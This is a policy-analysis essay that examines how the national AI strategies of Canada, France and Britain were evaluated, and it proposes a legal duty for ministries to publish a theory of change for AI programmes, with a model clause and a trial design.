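Canada's national AI strategy before AI for All is a good test of the method. Its second phase began in 2021 with C$443.8 million over ten years. The largest share, C$208 million, went to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academic chairs in AI. Another C$125 million went to five industry clusters that pay for commercial projects, and C$60 million went to three national AI institutes, Amii, Mila and Vector.

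Federal law required an evaluation, and the industry department that runs the strategy had its own audit and evaluation branch carry it out. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) is dated January 2025, but it must have been finished later, because it covers the period to 31 March 2025 and gives figures for the financial year that ended that day. The findings therefore describe the strategy in about spring 2025, a year before AI for All.

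The logic model in the evaluation lists only outcomes, in three tiers:

more collaboration, investment and support for research → firms better able to use AI, more shared knowledge and more specialists → economic and social benefits, and a strong international position.

It contains no activities and no reasons why one tier should lead to the next. An evaluator following Mayne's second step would have to add them, and some of the material is elsewhere in the evaluation. Interviewees said, for example, that leading researchers attract companies, which want to be near a pool of talent. ISED also argues that public money makes firms more willing to invest in AI projects because it lowers their risk. The evaluators could have tested both mechanisms.

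The evaluators relied on documents, programme data, four case studies, 38 interviews and five surveys.

| Group surveyed | Replies | People or firms approached | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of AI research chairs | 72 | 120 | 60% |
| Recipients of cluster funding | 34 | 61 | 56% |
| Industry partners of Mila | 68 | 228 | 30% |
| Industry partners of Vector | 34 | 112 | 30% |
| Industry partners of Amii | 67 | 334 | 20% |

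Only a quarter of the institutes' industry partners replied, and 79% of those reported a significant improvement in their AI capabilities. The share among all partners would be about 20% if none of the others had improved, and about 95% if all of them had. The real figure is probably well inside that range, but firms that benefited a lot from an institute are more likely to answer its survey. Vector ran its own survey.

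The 38 interviewees were 6 managers from the department, 14 executives or board members of the organisations that deliver the strategy, 15 research chairs and scientific advisers, and 3 members of a CIFAR programme committee. All of them ran, advised or received money from the strategy. They know it well, and they criticised its coordination and delays. But their "near-unanimous agreement" that public funding was important is to be expected. A firm that had been refused cluster money could have told the evaluators whether its project went ahead anyway.

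### Which links the evaluators tested

The table breaks the strategy's pathway into links and gives the main evidence for each.

| Link | Evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding keeps researchers in Canada | 61% of chairs had considered a post abroad | Partly |
| Chairs train more specialists | 310 graduates in 2023–24, against a target of 160 | Yes, by counting |
| Graduates take jobs in Canada that use their skills | None on where graduates went | No |
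| Institutes make firms better at AI | Firms' own reports | Partly |
| Cluster funding starts projects that would not have happened | 38% of recipients would not have proceeded | Partly |
| Projects lead to jobs and higher productivity | Recipients' own reports | Partly |
| Stronger firms and research benefit the country | International rankings | No |

The evidence is best for the first link. The number of chairs rose from 113 to 129 in two years, and many of their holders had seriously thought about leaving. In the survey, 42% also said that their research wouldn't have happened without CIFAR's money. These are the views of people who benefit from the strategy, and considering a job abroad is different from turning one down. But the mechanism is simple, the researchers had alternatives, and the number of chairs rose as expected, so the strategy probably helped to keep some of them.

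There is less evidence for the later steps in the pathway. Among firms that worked with the institutes, 58% reported moderate or significant gains in productivity, but only 12% reported higher revenue and 4% higher profit. The gains may have been small, or too recent to appear in the accounts. Recipients of cluster funding, which covered part of the cost of whole projects, did better, with half reporting higher revenue.

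For the cluster projects, the evaluators could also compare a forecast with a result. Project reports had predicted 562 new jobs by 2025–26, as well as 1,006 existing jobs maintained. Survey respondents reported an average of 3.6 new full-time jobs per project, which ISED extrapolated to all 45 projects:

3.6 × 45 = 162 jobs, or 29% of the forecast.

Missing replies probably don't explain the gap. If the replies cover about 25 projects, those projects created about 90 jobs, and the other 20 would have needed to create about 24 jobs each to reach 562. ISED suggests that delays are the likely cause. This has some support, because by 2023–24 the clusters had received only $21 million of the $48 million in their funding agreements. But the forecast may also have been too high from the start. If the total is still near 162 once the projects have spent their money, delays can't explain the gap.

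Not all of the 162 jobs are due to the strategy. The 38% of funded project leads who said they would not have proceeded without the money amount to about a dozen people. If their projects were of average size, those projects account for

0.38 × 162 ≈ 62 jobs.

The other leads said they would have gone ahead with a smaller project, with fewer staff, or an average of 1.7 years later. Their grants therefore account for part of the other 100 jobs. However, 34% of leads mentioned seeking other federal money, so some projects might have received public support through another program. All of the leads had a reason to call the grant important. Comparing funded firms with applicants that narrowly missed out would have been a better test.

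The evaluators acknowledge in an appendix that "measuring attribution" is a limitation, because the federal government runs many other AI programmes. They tried to address it by asking more of the people involved ("various ecosystem stakeholders") about the strategy's specific impact.

### Rankings as a measure of benefit

ISED measured the strategy's ultimate outcomes using two international rankings. The first target was for Canada to place at least fourth among the G7 countries in the Global AI Index, published by the news company Tortoise, and Canada met it by placing third. The second target was to rank second in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy index, but Canada fell to third. ISED attributes Canada's decline in the rankings to slow adoption and commercialisation.

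Both indices mix measures of research, investment and infrastructure, so a high rank mainly shows that a country is active in AI, not that its people are better off. A country's rank also depends on what other countries do. In 2019 Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers, second only to the United States. By 2022 it had 3% and ranked sixth. Its research community had kept growing, but those of other countries had grown faster. A strategy can therefore succeed while the country falls in the rankings, or fail while the country rises.

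The share of businesses that use AI would be a direct measure of one intended benefit. ISED reports that only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024. The share has risen a lot since, but the strategy can hardly have caused much of the rise directly. The institutes had reached 713 partners, in a country with more than a million businesses. Even if every partner had been a Canadian business that adopted AI because of the institutes, the national rate would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. Cheap chatbots, which any firm could try without a government programme, are a much better explanation.

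The evidence indicates that the strategy helped to keep researchers in Canada and train specialists, and that it enabled a small number of commercial projects. ISED concludes that the strategy has been "contributing to economic growth", but nobody has shown what it did for the wider economy. The 2026 strategy depends much more on these wider effects, since it promises 60% adoption and up to 250,000 jobs.

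### France's two phases

France began its national AI strategy in 2018 and has moved through its phases without stopping to evaluate them. The Cour des comptes, the national court of auditors, published the most thorough account of the results, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, in November 2025.

The government committed about €1.3 billion in the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, and nearly half of it went to research. It committed only €114 million of the €390 million it had planned for spreading AI through the economy, and none of the €128 million it had planned for university courses below doctoral level. Officials gradually stopped tracking their own indicators. The administration had great difficulty reconstructing the budget figures when the auditors asked for them.

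The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy. The government announced it in November 2021 without an overall evaluation of the first. (The court itself evaluated the research part, but only in 2023.) It then cut the planned state budget by a third, to about €1.06 billion, and changed its priorities after ChatGPT appeared. By 30 June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The often-quoted figure of 35% is the ratio of those two numbers, and measured against the whole budget the share is lower:

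289 ÷ 830 ≈ 35%, but 289 ÷ 1,055 ≈ 27%.

The research results are good. The first phase built up a network of AI institutes and a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, where demand has exceeded capacity after every extension. France now has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third most in the world. Private partners contributed far more than the required 20% to the newer research centres. The number of French AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to over 1,000.

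The Cour des comptes also cites France's rise from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, but this is weaker evidence. Research capacity changes slowly, and the government committed the first money for its largest research programme only in late 2024, so the rise probably has other causes.

The auditors concluded that the second phase did not achieve its main aim of speeding up the spread of AI through the economy. Only one programme, IA Booster, helped ordinary firms adopt AI. About 700 small and medium-sized firms began a paid assessment of how they could use it, and about 120 went on to choose a solution and plan how to introduce it. A further stage would have helped firms try out their chosen solution, but the government never funded that stage. Officials in charge of the strategy consider the results mixed and doubt that such individual advice can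 ever reach enough firms.

### Whether the theory or the delivery failed

Delivery was clearly poor. Most programmes started one to three years after the government announced them, and more than twenty bodies shared the management of the first phase. For the largest research programme, three years passed between the announcement and the first commitment of money. Because the measures had barely begun, they provided little evidence about the theory behind them.

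The strategy also gave adoption little money, which late delivery doesn't explain. IA Booster had €10 million, or 1% of the second phase's budget. The original plan gave it €25 million out of €1.5 billion, less than 2%. Even if officials had spent the whole budget on time, the strategy would still have done very little to persuade a typical firm to use AI.

The government put its money into the supply of AI because it expected French start-ups to spread AI faster and more widely than advice to individual firms could. This theory of change leaves out an important link, which is why an ordinary firm would buy what the start-ups produce. There was already evidence that this link was weak. In the first phase, a programme called Challenges IA paired developers with companies and public bodies that had a problem to solve. According to an evaluation by the economy ministry, these organisations adopted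 the resulting technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether it was robust enough for their purposes.

The strategy's programmes relied on opposite theories of how research becomes products. One programme funded gradual development, on the view that this path needed speeding up. Others assumed that this step-by-step path suits AI badly. Both theories may be right for different technologies, but an evaluation could have compared them before the government launched the next phase.

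So the larger fault lay in the theory, and poor delivery made it harder to see. It is too early to rule out that a strong domestic industry may yet bring AI to French firms, because general-purpose technologies take decades to spread, as the auditors point out. But future evaluators could not simply credit the strategy with a rise in adoption. France is already among the five countries where people use AI most, partly through informal channels, so adoption could rise sharply whatever the strategy does.

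The government launched a third phase in 2025, again without the in-depth evaluation of earlier phases that the Cour des comptes calls indispensable. This omission is not unusual, as fewer than half of the governments that answered the question in the European parallel audit had a way to evaluate their AI projects.

In July 2026 a member of parliament, Antoine Valentin, also asked the minister for AI for the results of both phases, objective by objective, in a written question titled *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. One measurable objective was to win 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI (AI that runs inside devices such as cars and robots) by 2025. Valentin also says the court found that the post of national AI coordinator was empty for eight months, until March 2026. The court's report came out four months before the vacancy ended, so the full figure must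 have another source.

### Britain's audit and progress reports

One aim of the British government's 2021 National AI Strategy was for the public sector to set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found no coherent plan for achieving this aim. Many bodies shared the work, but the government had not given them clear responsibilities, an implementation plan or performance measures. In March 2022, it had disbanded the group overseeing delivery. The action plan that followed in July summarised what departments were doing but included no measures for the outcome.

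In such a case, an evaluator can't properly reach Mayne's third step, because nobody has defined success. The auditors could only describe activity. In a survey in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 government bodies were using AI, typically in one or two applications, and 70% were testing or planning uses. A standard for publishing information about the algorithms that departments use, which bears directly on setting an example, was "not widely used". The National Audit Office also noted that officials had identified almost a third of civil service tasks as open to automation but had not examined whether automating them was feasible or what it would cost. It recommended that the government publish measures that reflect the outcomes it wants.

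Governments, plans and departments have since changed. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took evidence on the audit (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Officials said the new government had moved the main digital units, including its AI incubator, into the science department and merged them. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, said the change had "pretty comprehensively addressed" the confusion over who was accountable. She also acknowledged that the government was starting from a weak position, telling the committee that a new review of digital government was "not a good assessment".

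The merger addresses one of the auditors' two criticisms by making one organisation responsible. It doesn't address the other, because that organisation can still count pilots and licences for years without finding out whether services have improved. It was also too early to judge the merger at the time of the hearing, because the units' budgets and staff had not yet moved.

A year later, in January 2026, the government published a progress report and a dashboard for its newer plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Both mainly track whether the government has carried out the plan's 50 recommendations. This is an improvement on 2021, because anyone can now see which actions are late. But a completed action is at most an output. The government can mark the appointment of "AI Sector Champions" as complete on the day they start work, even if no firm later adopts AI because of them. Figures on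 use, such as those for chest X-rays, are only one step closer to outcomes.

A better dashboard would list, next to each action, the first change it should produce outside government and the date by which that change should appear. For the champions, this might be the share of firms in their sector that have tried a tool the champions recommended, compared with the share in a sector that has no champion yet.

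### Wrong theory, weak delivery or too early

When a promised outcome has not appeared, a government can change the policy, manage it better or wait. The right choice depends on the cause, and each cause has different signs.

| | Wrong theory | Weak delivery | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | On time and at the planned scale | Late, small or missing | In place, but only recently |
| Next link | Fails even where the programme was strongest | Holds where the programme arrived | Early links hold, later ones are not yet due |
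| What users report | They have the tool or the skill and see no use for it | They never received it, or it came too late | They are using it and can name the next step |
| Sensible response | Change the policy | Fix the management or the budget | Keep measuring until a fixed date |

The French Challenges IA show the first pattern. Developers produced solutions, as planned, but the sponsors mostly didn't adopt them. The assumption that solutions made for a challenge would be good enough to use was wrong, and funding more challenges would not have changed that.

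Canada delivered poorly on its plan to give AI researchers more computing power. The second phase included $40 million for it, but procurement and disagreements over how to share the processors delayed most of the work by one to two years. Meanwhile, large language models sharply increased demand, and the government announced a separate $2 billion investment. The delays don't show whether computing power helps researchers, but interviewees thought it did and said that access to it attracts talent.

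France's newer research centres are the best example of a result that is not due yet. They should raise the number of people completing AI courses from about 39,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 a year by 2030. The government committed funding to the centres in late 2024 and planned to measure the first results in 2026. Few students could have completed a new degree by the time of the audit.

Evaluators should check delivery first, because they can't test a theory that was never put into practice. Weak delivery can also hide a wrong theory, as it did in France, where officials could blame slow spending for missing a result that the budget was never designed to achieve. Evaluators can distinguish weak delivery from a wrong theory by looking at places where delivery went well. If the expected change didn't happen there either, better management elsewhere won't produce it.

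"Too early" is the easiest explanation to abuse, since a government can repeat it every year. The remedy is to work out in advance when each link should become visible. For IA Booster, firms needed eight to ten months to get from first interest to a project they could start. Suppose that installing the software takes another six months, and that a firm needs a full year of accounts to show a gain. The first productivity results should then appear after

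10 + 6 + 12 = 28 months.

For firms that joined in January 2024, that means May 2026. The French auditors used figures from June 2025, so they could not yet have seen any productivity gains. But they could already count the firms, and 120 would be too few to change the national economy however long the auditors waited.

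## Designing and judging a theory-of-change requirement

If a law had required ministers in France to explain in 2021 why ordinary firms would buy the products of French AI start-ups, a trade association or an opposition politician could have challenged the explanation before the government spent the money.

Such a duty might make governments more accountable for a programme, in the sense that someone outside government could see that a link has failed, ask about it and get a response. The French member of parliament Antoine Valentin could ask for the strategy's results, but only in terms of distant objectives, because the government had published no list of links.

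### What governments already have to write down

Canada comes closest to requiring a theory of change. Under its Policy on Results, in force since 2016, every federal programme needs a profile that lists its outputs, outcomes and indicators. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Results* (2016) says the profile should include "a logic model, program theory or similar program design tool", but only "where appropriate". A department can therefore submit a logic model that doesn't explain how outputs lead to outcomes, or decide that its programme needs no such tool. A committee of the department's own senior officials reviews the profiles.

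People outside government can't read the profiles. Faragone (2026), an official who works on the policy, states in the slides *Treasury Board Policy on Results* that departments send them to the Treasury Board's secretariat for information and that they are "not public". Canadians can read evaluations, which departments must carry out every five years for grant programmes that spend at least $5 million a year. Managers must publish an action plan in response, but by then the money has usually been spent.

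The policy also doesn't cover spending through the Income Tax Act (Lester and Robidoux 2026, *Putting Programs to the Test*). The tax relief in AI for All would therefore probably not be evaluated, although it is one of the few measures in that strategy that could reach most firms.

Since 2024, officials in Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, have had to attach an evaluation plan to any business case they send to the department's investment committee for funding, or justify having no evaluation (Cabinet Office, 2026). The rule covers only the department's own spending, and the department's progress report doesn't show how often the committee has sent a proposal back. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs much of Britain's AI policy, announced that every programme above £40 million would need a steering group for its evaluation,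 partly to bring in outside criticism (DSIT, 2025).

The United States has relied on statutes. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 made agencies publish goals, measures and progress reports. Congress revised it in 2010, adding quarterly reviews and a named leader for every goal. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires agencies to write a "learning agenda", a plan for answering their most important policy questions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the President, has since simplified this duty. Under OMB's *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), agencies will publish a single plan with three to five priority questions and update it every year. An agency can comply by asking whether a programme works, without explaining why it expects the programme to work.

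The UK's former Department for International Development (DFID) went further in asking for explanations. It had worked formally with theories of change since 2010, and it commissioned a review to make its approach more consistent. The resulting *Review of the Use of 'Theory of Change' in International Development* (Vogel, 2012) found wide agreement on what a theory of change should contain but concluded that it is "best kept flexible, not prescribed".

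| Duty | What officials must write | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Policy on Results | Outcomes, indicators and sometimes a programme theory | Senior officials in the same department | Advice to the department's head, and an action plan after each evaluation |
| UK Cabinet Office rule | An evaluation plan, or a reason for having none | The department's investment committee | The committee can refuse the money |
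| US, GPRA and its 2010 revision | Goals, measures and progress reports | Agency leaders, OMB and Congress | Quarterly reviews of the main goals |
| US, Evidence Act | Priority questions and plans for answering them | OMB, with periodic audits for Congress | Recommendations from auditors |
| UK aid department | A theory of change for its programmes | Practice varied | Vogel advised leaving room for revision |

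None of these duties passes all three parts of the test. Canada has the explanations but does not publish them, the Cabinet Office has a sanction but asks only for an evaluation plan, and the American laws make a great deal public but do not require anyone to explain mechanisms.

Canada's rules for regulations are a better precedent than its rules for spending. Before a new regulation takes effect, officials must show that its benefits exceed its costs, and they publish the analysis. Lester and Robidoux report that the government has successfully enforced this requirement, which shows that a government can make itself publish its reasoning before it acts. A ministry could still meet such a requirement by confidently citing a figure that assumes the behaviour it hopes to bring about, as the IMF's growth estimate for Britain assumed that AI would be adopted.

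### Paperwork, decisions and outcomes

Laws of this kind reliably produce documents. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 89% of Canadian federal programmes had suitable performance measures in 2023–24, against a target of 90%. The Data Foundation (2025), a non-profit that promotes the use of data in government, reported that 95% of large American agencies had published a learning agenda by late 2024.

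The effect on decisions is much weaker. *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage?* (Moynihan and Lavertu, 2012) examines GPRA and a later scheme, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). Under PART, the Bush administration graded 1,015 programmes on their design, planning, management and results, and the grades fed into the President's budget. The study uses surveys of federal managers from 2000, when 53% had been involved in GPRA, and from 2007, when 31% had been involved in PART. It compares managers who had been involved with those who had not, adjusting for agency, seniority, freedom to make decisions and several other differences.

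Moynihan and Lavertu distinguish purposeful use of performance data, such as moving money or changing how staff work, from passive use, which means revising goals and measures. Involvement in PART raised by 12.5 percentage points the share of managers who made heavy use of data to refine their measures, while the share who made heavy use of it to reward employees was 3 points lower. Managers involved in PART or GPRA were somewhat more likely to use data to change work processes, and those involved in GPRA were somewhat more likely to use it to set priorities, but involvement had no significant effect on most purposeful uses.

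Managers were not assigned to these reforms at random, and those who already liked working with data may have been keener to take part, which would make the reforms look more effective than they were. The comparison could also understate the reforms' effect, because a reform that changed a whole agency would have changed the uninvolved managers too.

Their explanation for the pattern is that managers do the part of a requirement that others can see. A congressional committee can easily check whether a plan contains the goal it asked for, but it can't watch a manager decide how to divide a budget. A ministry that had to publish a theory of change could likewise fill in every heading and run the programme exactly as before.

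The 2010 revision seems to have worked better. *Tools of Control?* (Kroll and Moynihan, 2021) extended the analysis to four surveys covering 17 years and found that exposure to the new law's routines was associated with more purposeful use of data. PART's effects, by contrast, followed a partisan pattern. Kroll and Moynihan argue that civil servants are less likely to see a scheme as an ideological tool when it is set by statute than when it is a President's own. This favours putting a theory-of-change duty into law, with support from more than one party.

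But federal managers as a whole did not report using more data in the years after 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, combines 11 survey questions into an index of data use from 1 to 5. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) reports scores of 3.46 in 2007, 3.41 in 2013, 3.39 in 2017 and 3.64 in 2020. Both findings can be true. Quarterly reviews may help the managers who attend them, but the average may not rise if few attend or if use declines elsewhere. Learning agendas can hardly explain the rise in 2020, because agencies did not have to include them in their strategic plans until 2022. GAO also ran the 2020 survey during the pandemic, when managers may have had unusual reasons to look at data, and only 56% of those it approached replied.

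In the same survey, about 95% of managers said they had at least one type of evidence about their programmes, but generally only half to two-thirds of those who had it reported using it, according to GAO. The Data Foundation cites a more favourable survey from November 2024, in which 83% of federal evaluation officials said the Evidence Act was helping them achieve their missions. These officials' jobs depend on evaluation, so their approval is weak evidence that anyone acted on their work.

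The system was also fragile. Within three months of that survey, the Data Foundation reported widespread cancellations of federal research. A commentary in Government Executive (2026) argues that the Evidence Act required plans without securing the staff, money and outside contacts to carry them out.

Canada's experience suggests that evaluators given a vague duty tend to comply in the easiest way. Federal evaluators must assess whether a programme is efficient, but official guidance lists 16 ways to do so, many of them qualitative. Lester reviewed 48 evaluations from eight departments and found only four that assessed whether the public got value for its money, although about 70% of the programmes had economic objectives clear enough to compare benefits and costs.

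One Canadian department does much better under the same policy. Employment and Social Development Canada matched unemployed people who took training with similar people who didn't, and followed both groups through tax and benefit records. Trainees gave up almost $11,000 in earnings while they studied and gained almost $28,000 over the next ten years. After programme costs of about $10,200 and the economic cost of raising taxes to fund them, the net gain to society was around $5,500 per person. The policy applies to other departments too, so this one probably does better because of its data and skilled staff, without which a new requirement would add little.

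The surveys of managers record what officials say they did with information, so they can't show whether public services improved as a result. Canada's tracking has a similar limit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2026) will now judge the policy by whether departments report their data and by the share of programmes they have evaluated within five years, with a target of at least 65%. Neither measure would show whether an evaluation changed a programme. The British government has recognised this problem. The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, says in its strategy for 2026 to 2029 that it is moving from checking that evaluations happen to making sure that evidence shapes decisions.

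### Objections to a duty to explain

AI changes quickly, and a ministry that has to defend its 2024 plan may be slow to drop it in 2026. France rightly changed its priorities after ChatGPT appeared. A theory of change can stay useful if it is revised every year. The parts about people go out of date more slowly than the parts about software, because owners of small firms will still need a reason to change their routines when the next model comes out. Yearly revision also lets a ministry rewrite its predictions after seeing the results, so the old versions have to stay public.

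Politicians also object, usually in private, that vague wording holds coalitions together. A union may support an AI training scheme because it expects higher wages, and an employers' association because it expects to hire fewer people. If ministers had to choose one of these mechanisms, they might lose the scheme. But they could publish both expectations, then record wages and staff numbers to find out which was right. Some deals would still collapse once each side saw the other's reasons in print, including some worth having. This is a reason to apply the duty when a ministry commits money, and not during the earlier negotiations.

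A strategy may also exist mainly to signal and persuade, as Heumann and Zahn argued about the first ones. Governments can reasonably tell investors and voters that AI matters without explaining every sentence. But a forecast of 250,000 jobs persuades people because it looks like the result of an analysis, so a minister who uses such a figure should be able to say where it comes from. If the signal is meant to produce the promised outcomes, that is a mechanism too. For example, someone can check the claim that foreign firms will build laboratories in a country because they expect stable rules by asking the firms.

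The record of performance targets is more worrying. Once a number affects a budget, officials have reasons to improve it by any available means. A training agency with a target for completed courses can make the courses shorter. A theory of change offers some protection because it states what the number is supposed to represent, so an outsider can notice when it no longer does. Moynihan and Lavertu also found that managers used performance data more when they could connect the measures to their agency's mission and to cause and effect. But explanations can become a ritual, with consultants supplying the same text to every ministry. Because targets invite manipulation, funding should depend on whether a ministry has answered the questions and never on whether it hit its target.

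Development workers have long complained that diagrams of boxes and arrows misdescribe complex systems. Oxfam's *Theories of change logframes on steroids*, a blog post about a DFID seminar on Vogel's draft, uses its title to compare theories of change to logframes, the rigid planning tables that aid agencies already used. In the post, Jake Allen of the charity Christian Aid says people keep reaching for new tools and "losing the big picture". AI policy does contain feedback loops, such as the effect of adoption on specialists' pay, but prose can describe a loop better than an arrow can. Vogel's advice against prescription is a good argument against a compulsory template, but a law can prescribe the questions a strategy must answer and leave the format open.

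Complexity also makes distant outcomes hard to trace. DSIT lists three reasons why technology programmes are difficult to evaluate. They fund the most promising proposals, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Their benefits can take decades to appear, and they spread indirectly through the economy. All three problems are smaller for the early steps of the pathway. Within a year, a ministry can learn whether the intended researchers are using a computing centre, even though it may never learn how much the centre added to GDP.

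Small states have the strongest practical objection to the requirement, because they may have only a handful of trained evaluators. Faragone reports that even in Canada, small departments struggle to meet the Policy on Results, and the directive already exempts them from parts of the policy. DSIT expects to spend roughly 1 to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it. For a €500,000 scheme, that would be €5,000 to €50,000, and the lower amount would barely pay for a survey. Writing down a mechanism costs much less than evaluating one. Rwanda could explain in a page why trained people will find work that uses their skills, and neighbouring countries could share the experts who review these explanations.

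### Choices that decide whether the duty works

The requirement should apply to programmes above a spending threshold and to any published forecast of results, including results that ministers expect from tax relief. Applying it to every sentence in a strategy would create too much work for writers and readers. Lester and Robidoux suggest a threshold of $10 million to $15 million for compulsory value-for-money studies in Canada. A short written explanation costs less than such a study, so its threshold could be lower.

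Publication matters most, because outsiders can't question a theory of change they haven't seen. Canada could start at very little cost by releasing the programme profiles it already has. Officials might then write more cautiously and keep their real doubts for internal papers. An independent reader can limit this by publicly rejecting explanations that don't say how deployment would produce the promised outcomes.

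Whoever checks the ministry's answers should not work for the ministry. Lester and Robidoux cite Mayne, who developed contribution analysis, for the point that no one can reasonably expect a department's evaluators to question a programme their own minister has endorsed. They propose an independent evaluator general who would challenge departments' evaluations and do some of the evaluation work. A state audit office could do this job with fewer new staff, if it judges only whether the ministry has answered the questions. If it also approved the policy, it would later have to audit its own advice.

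The remaining choice is when to penalize a ministry. The most sensible trigger is a missing answer, because a ministry that loses nothing by staying silent may never reply. Under the Cabinet Office's rule, for example, the committee can refuse a proposal that has neither an evaluation plan nor a reason for lacking one. If a ministry instead lost money whenever a link in its theory of change failed, it would hide failures or predict very little.

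### A model clause

No government has adopted the following wording. It is a draft for a country with a parliament and an independent audit office.

1. Before a minister commits more than €10 million to a programme under the national AI strategy, or publishes a forecast of its results, the minister must publish a statement of at most four pages.
2. The statement must name the intended outcome, the people it should benefit and the expected date. For each step towards the outcome, it must state who will act differently and why, and give the evidence for and against.
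3. The statement must identify the assumption most likely to fail. It must also give the first change that people outside government should be able to observe, with a baseline, a date, a comparison and the result that would lead the minister to stop or redesign the programme.
4. Within 30 days, the audit office must publish its view on whether the statement answers these questions. The minister may not commit the money until it does.
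5. The minister must publish the result on the stated date and revise the statement every year. Earlier versions must remain public.
6. A parliamentary committee may put questions to the minister, including questions from the public. The minister must answer in writing within 60 days. If an answer is overdue, the minister may make no new commitments under the programme.

The second and fifth paragraphs let outsiders see when a link has failed, and the sixth lets them ask about it and requires the minister to answer. A missed target has no automatic penalty. Security programmes would need an exception for secret details, but the audit office would read the full version.

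Suppose a ministry plans to spend €20 million on free AI courses for 5,000 small firms. A weak statement might read:

> "The programme will give small firms the cutting-edge AI skills they need to compete. Better skills will increase adoption and raise productivity. We will monitor enrolment, completion and satisfaction."

On the scoring sheet used for Canada, both links score 1. The ministry asserts that skills lead to adoption and adoption to productivity, and it could report success on all three indicators if no firm ever used AI. An adequate statement would be longer:

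> "Owners tell us they cannot see which tasks AI could do for them. Each firm will send its owner and one employee to a course, where they will bring a weekly task, such as preparing quotes, and leave with a tested way of doing it with AI. They will keep using it because it saves time on work they already do and because the owner can change the firm's procedures. Firms will use the saved hours to quote for jobs they now turn down. The assumption most likely to fail is that owners will give staff time to practise. In our pilot, 27 of 60 firms still used AI for the task after six months and reported saving about four hours a week, but we had no comparison group and did not measure the hours. Half of the firms, chosen by lot, will start a year later. Six months after the first courses, we expect 40% of the trained firms to use AI every week for their chosen task, compared with 25% of those still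 waiting. If the gap is below 5 percentage points, we will stop enrolling firms."

This passage names a mechanism for each link. The first link scores 3 because the passage also gives some evidence for it. The second scores 2 because the evidence covers only the hours saved, not whether firms will use them to win more work. The ministry could draw on a small randomised trial of a digital course for senior British civil servants, which included a module on confidence with AI. The Cabinet Office reports that the course seemed to improve behaviour and attitudes but had no detectable effect on self-reported productivity. The productivity measures were new and untested, and civil servants differ from shopkeepers, but the result is a reason to doubt that better behaviour and attitudes automatically raise productivity.

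A good statement can also expose a bad programme. If the ministry's prediction is right, the number of firms that use AI because of the courses is

(0.40 − 0.25) × 5,000 = 750,

at a cost of €20 million ÷ 750, or about €26,700 each. Four hours a week for 46 weeks, at €30 an hour, is worth €5,520 a year. The programme would need almost five years to pay for itself, and few firms will still be using the same method by then. The stopping rule is too generous as well, since a gap of 5 points would mean 250 firms at €80,000 each. A member of the parliamentary committee could work this out in ten minutes and ask for a cheaper course. Nobody could do so from the weak statement.

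### Testing the requirement itself

The duty is a government programme too, and its own pathway is uncertain:

ministry publishes its reasons → outsiders find a weak link → minister responds → ministry changes the programme → people benefit.

The American surveys suggest that a theory-of-change requirement is most likely to fail between a programme's response to it and a change in the programme's decisions. A trial should therefore use changes in decisions as its main outcome. Before the trial starts, researchers would define what counts as a real change, such as moving a tenth of the budget, replacing a main activity or closing the programme. Coders who don't know which programmes had to publish a statement would then look for these changes in budgets and programme documents from the following two years, with the statements removed.

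The Cabinet Office has already used a suitable design to test evaluation training. In its trial of the Evaluation Academy, a course for government analysts, it randomly assigned participants to take the training first or join a waiting list. The training increased their confidence and expanded their professional networks, but did not significantly increase their technical knowledge. If the evaluators had asked only about confidence, the course would have looked like a complete success. A trial of the publication duty could mislead in the same way if it measured only the quality of the statements.

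The main difficulty is including enough programmes in the trial. If ministries would make a real change to 15% of programmes within two years without the duty and 30% with it, researchers would need about 120 programmes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 60 in each, they would miss it about half the time. Few AI strategies contain 240 programmes of any size, so a government would have to include programmes from other fields or run the trial jointly with other countries.

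Officials who learn to write statements for one programme may also start to plan their others differently, which would weaken the comparison. A government could avoid this by introducing the duty one department at a time, in random order, and comparing departments that have started with those still waiting. The United States missed a chance to do something similar with PART. OMB graded programmes in waves between 2003 and 2008, and a random order would have let researchers compare graded programmes with those not yet graded.

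The trial should also look for harm. Researchers could record how many staff hours each statement takes, how long it delays a programme, and whether ministers start to make fewer or vaguer promises. A change in promises would be hard to interpret, because the public benefits when a minister drops a forecast that nobody can explain, but the government becomes less accountable if ministers stop setting goals.

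Parliament could build the test into the law by making the duty expire after five years unless members vote to renew it. It should also define failure in advance. If the statements became clearer but ministries changed no more programmes than before, the duty would only have added paperwork, and parliament should redesign it or let it lapse.
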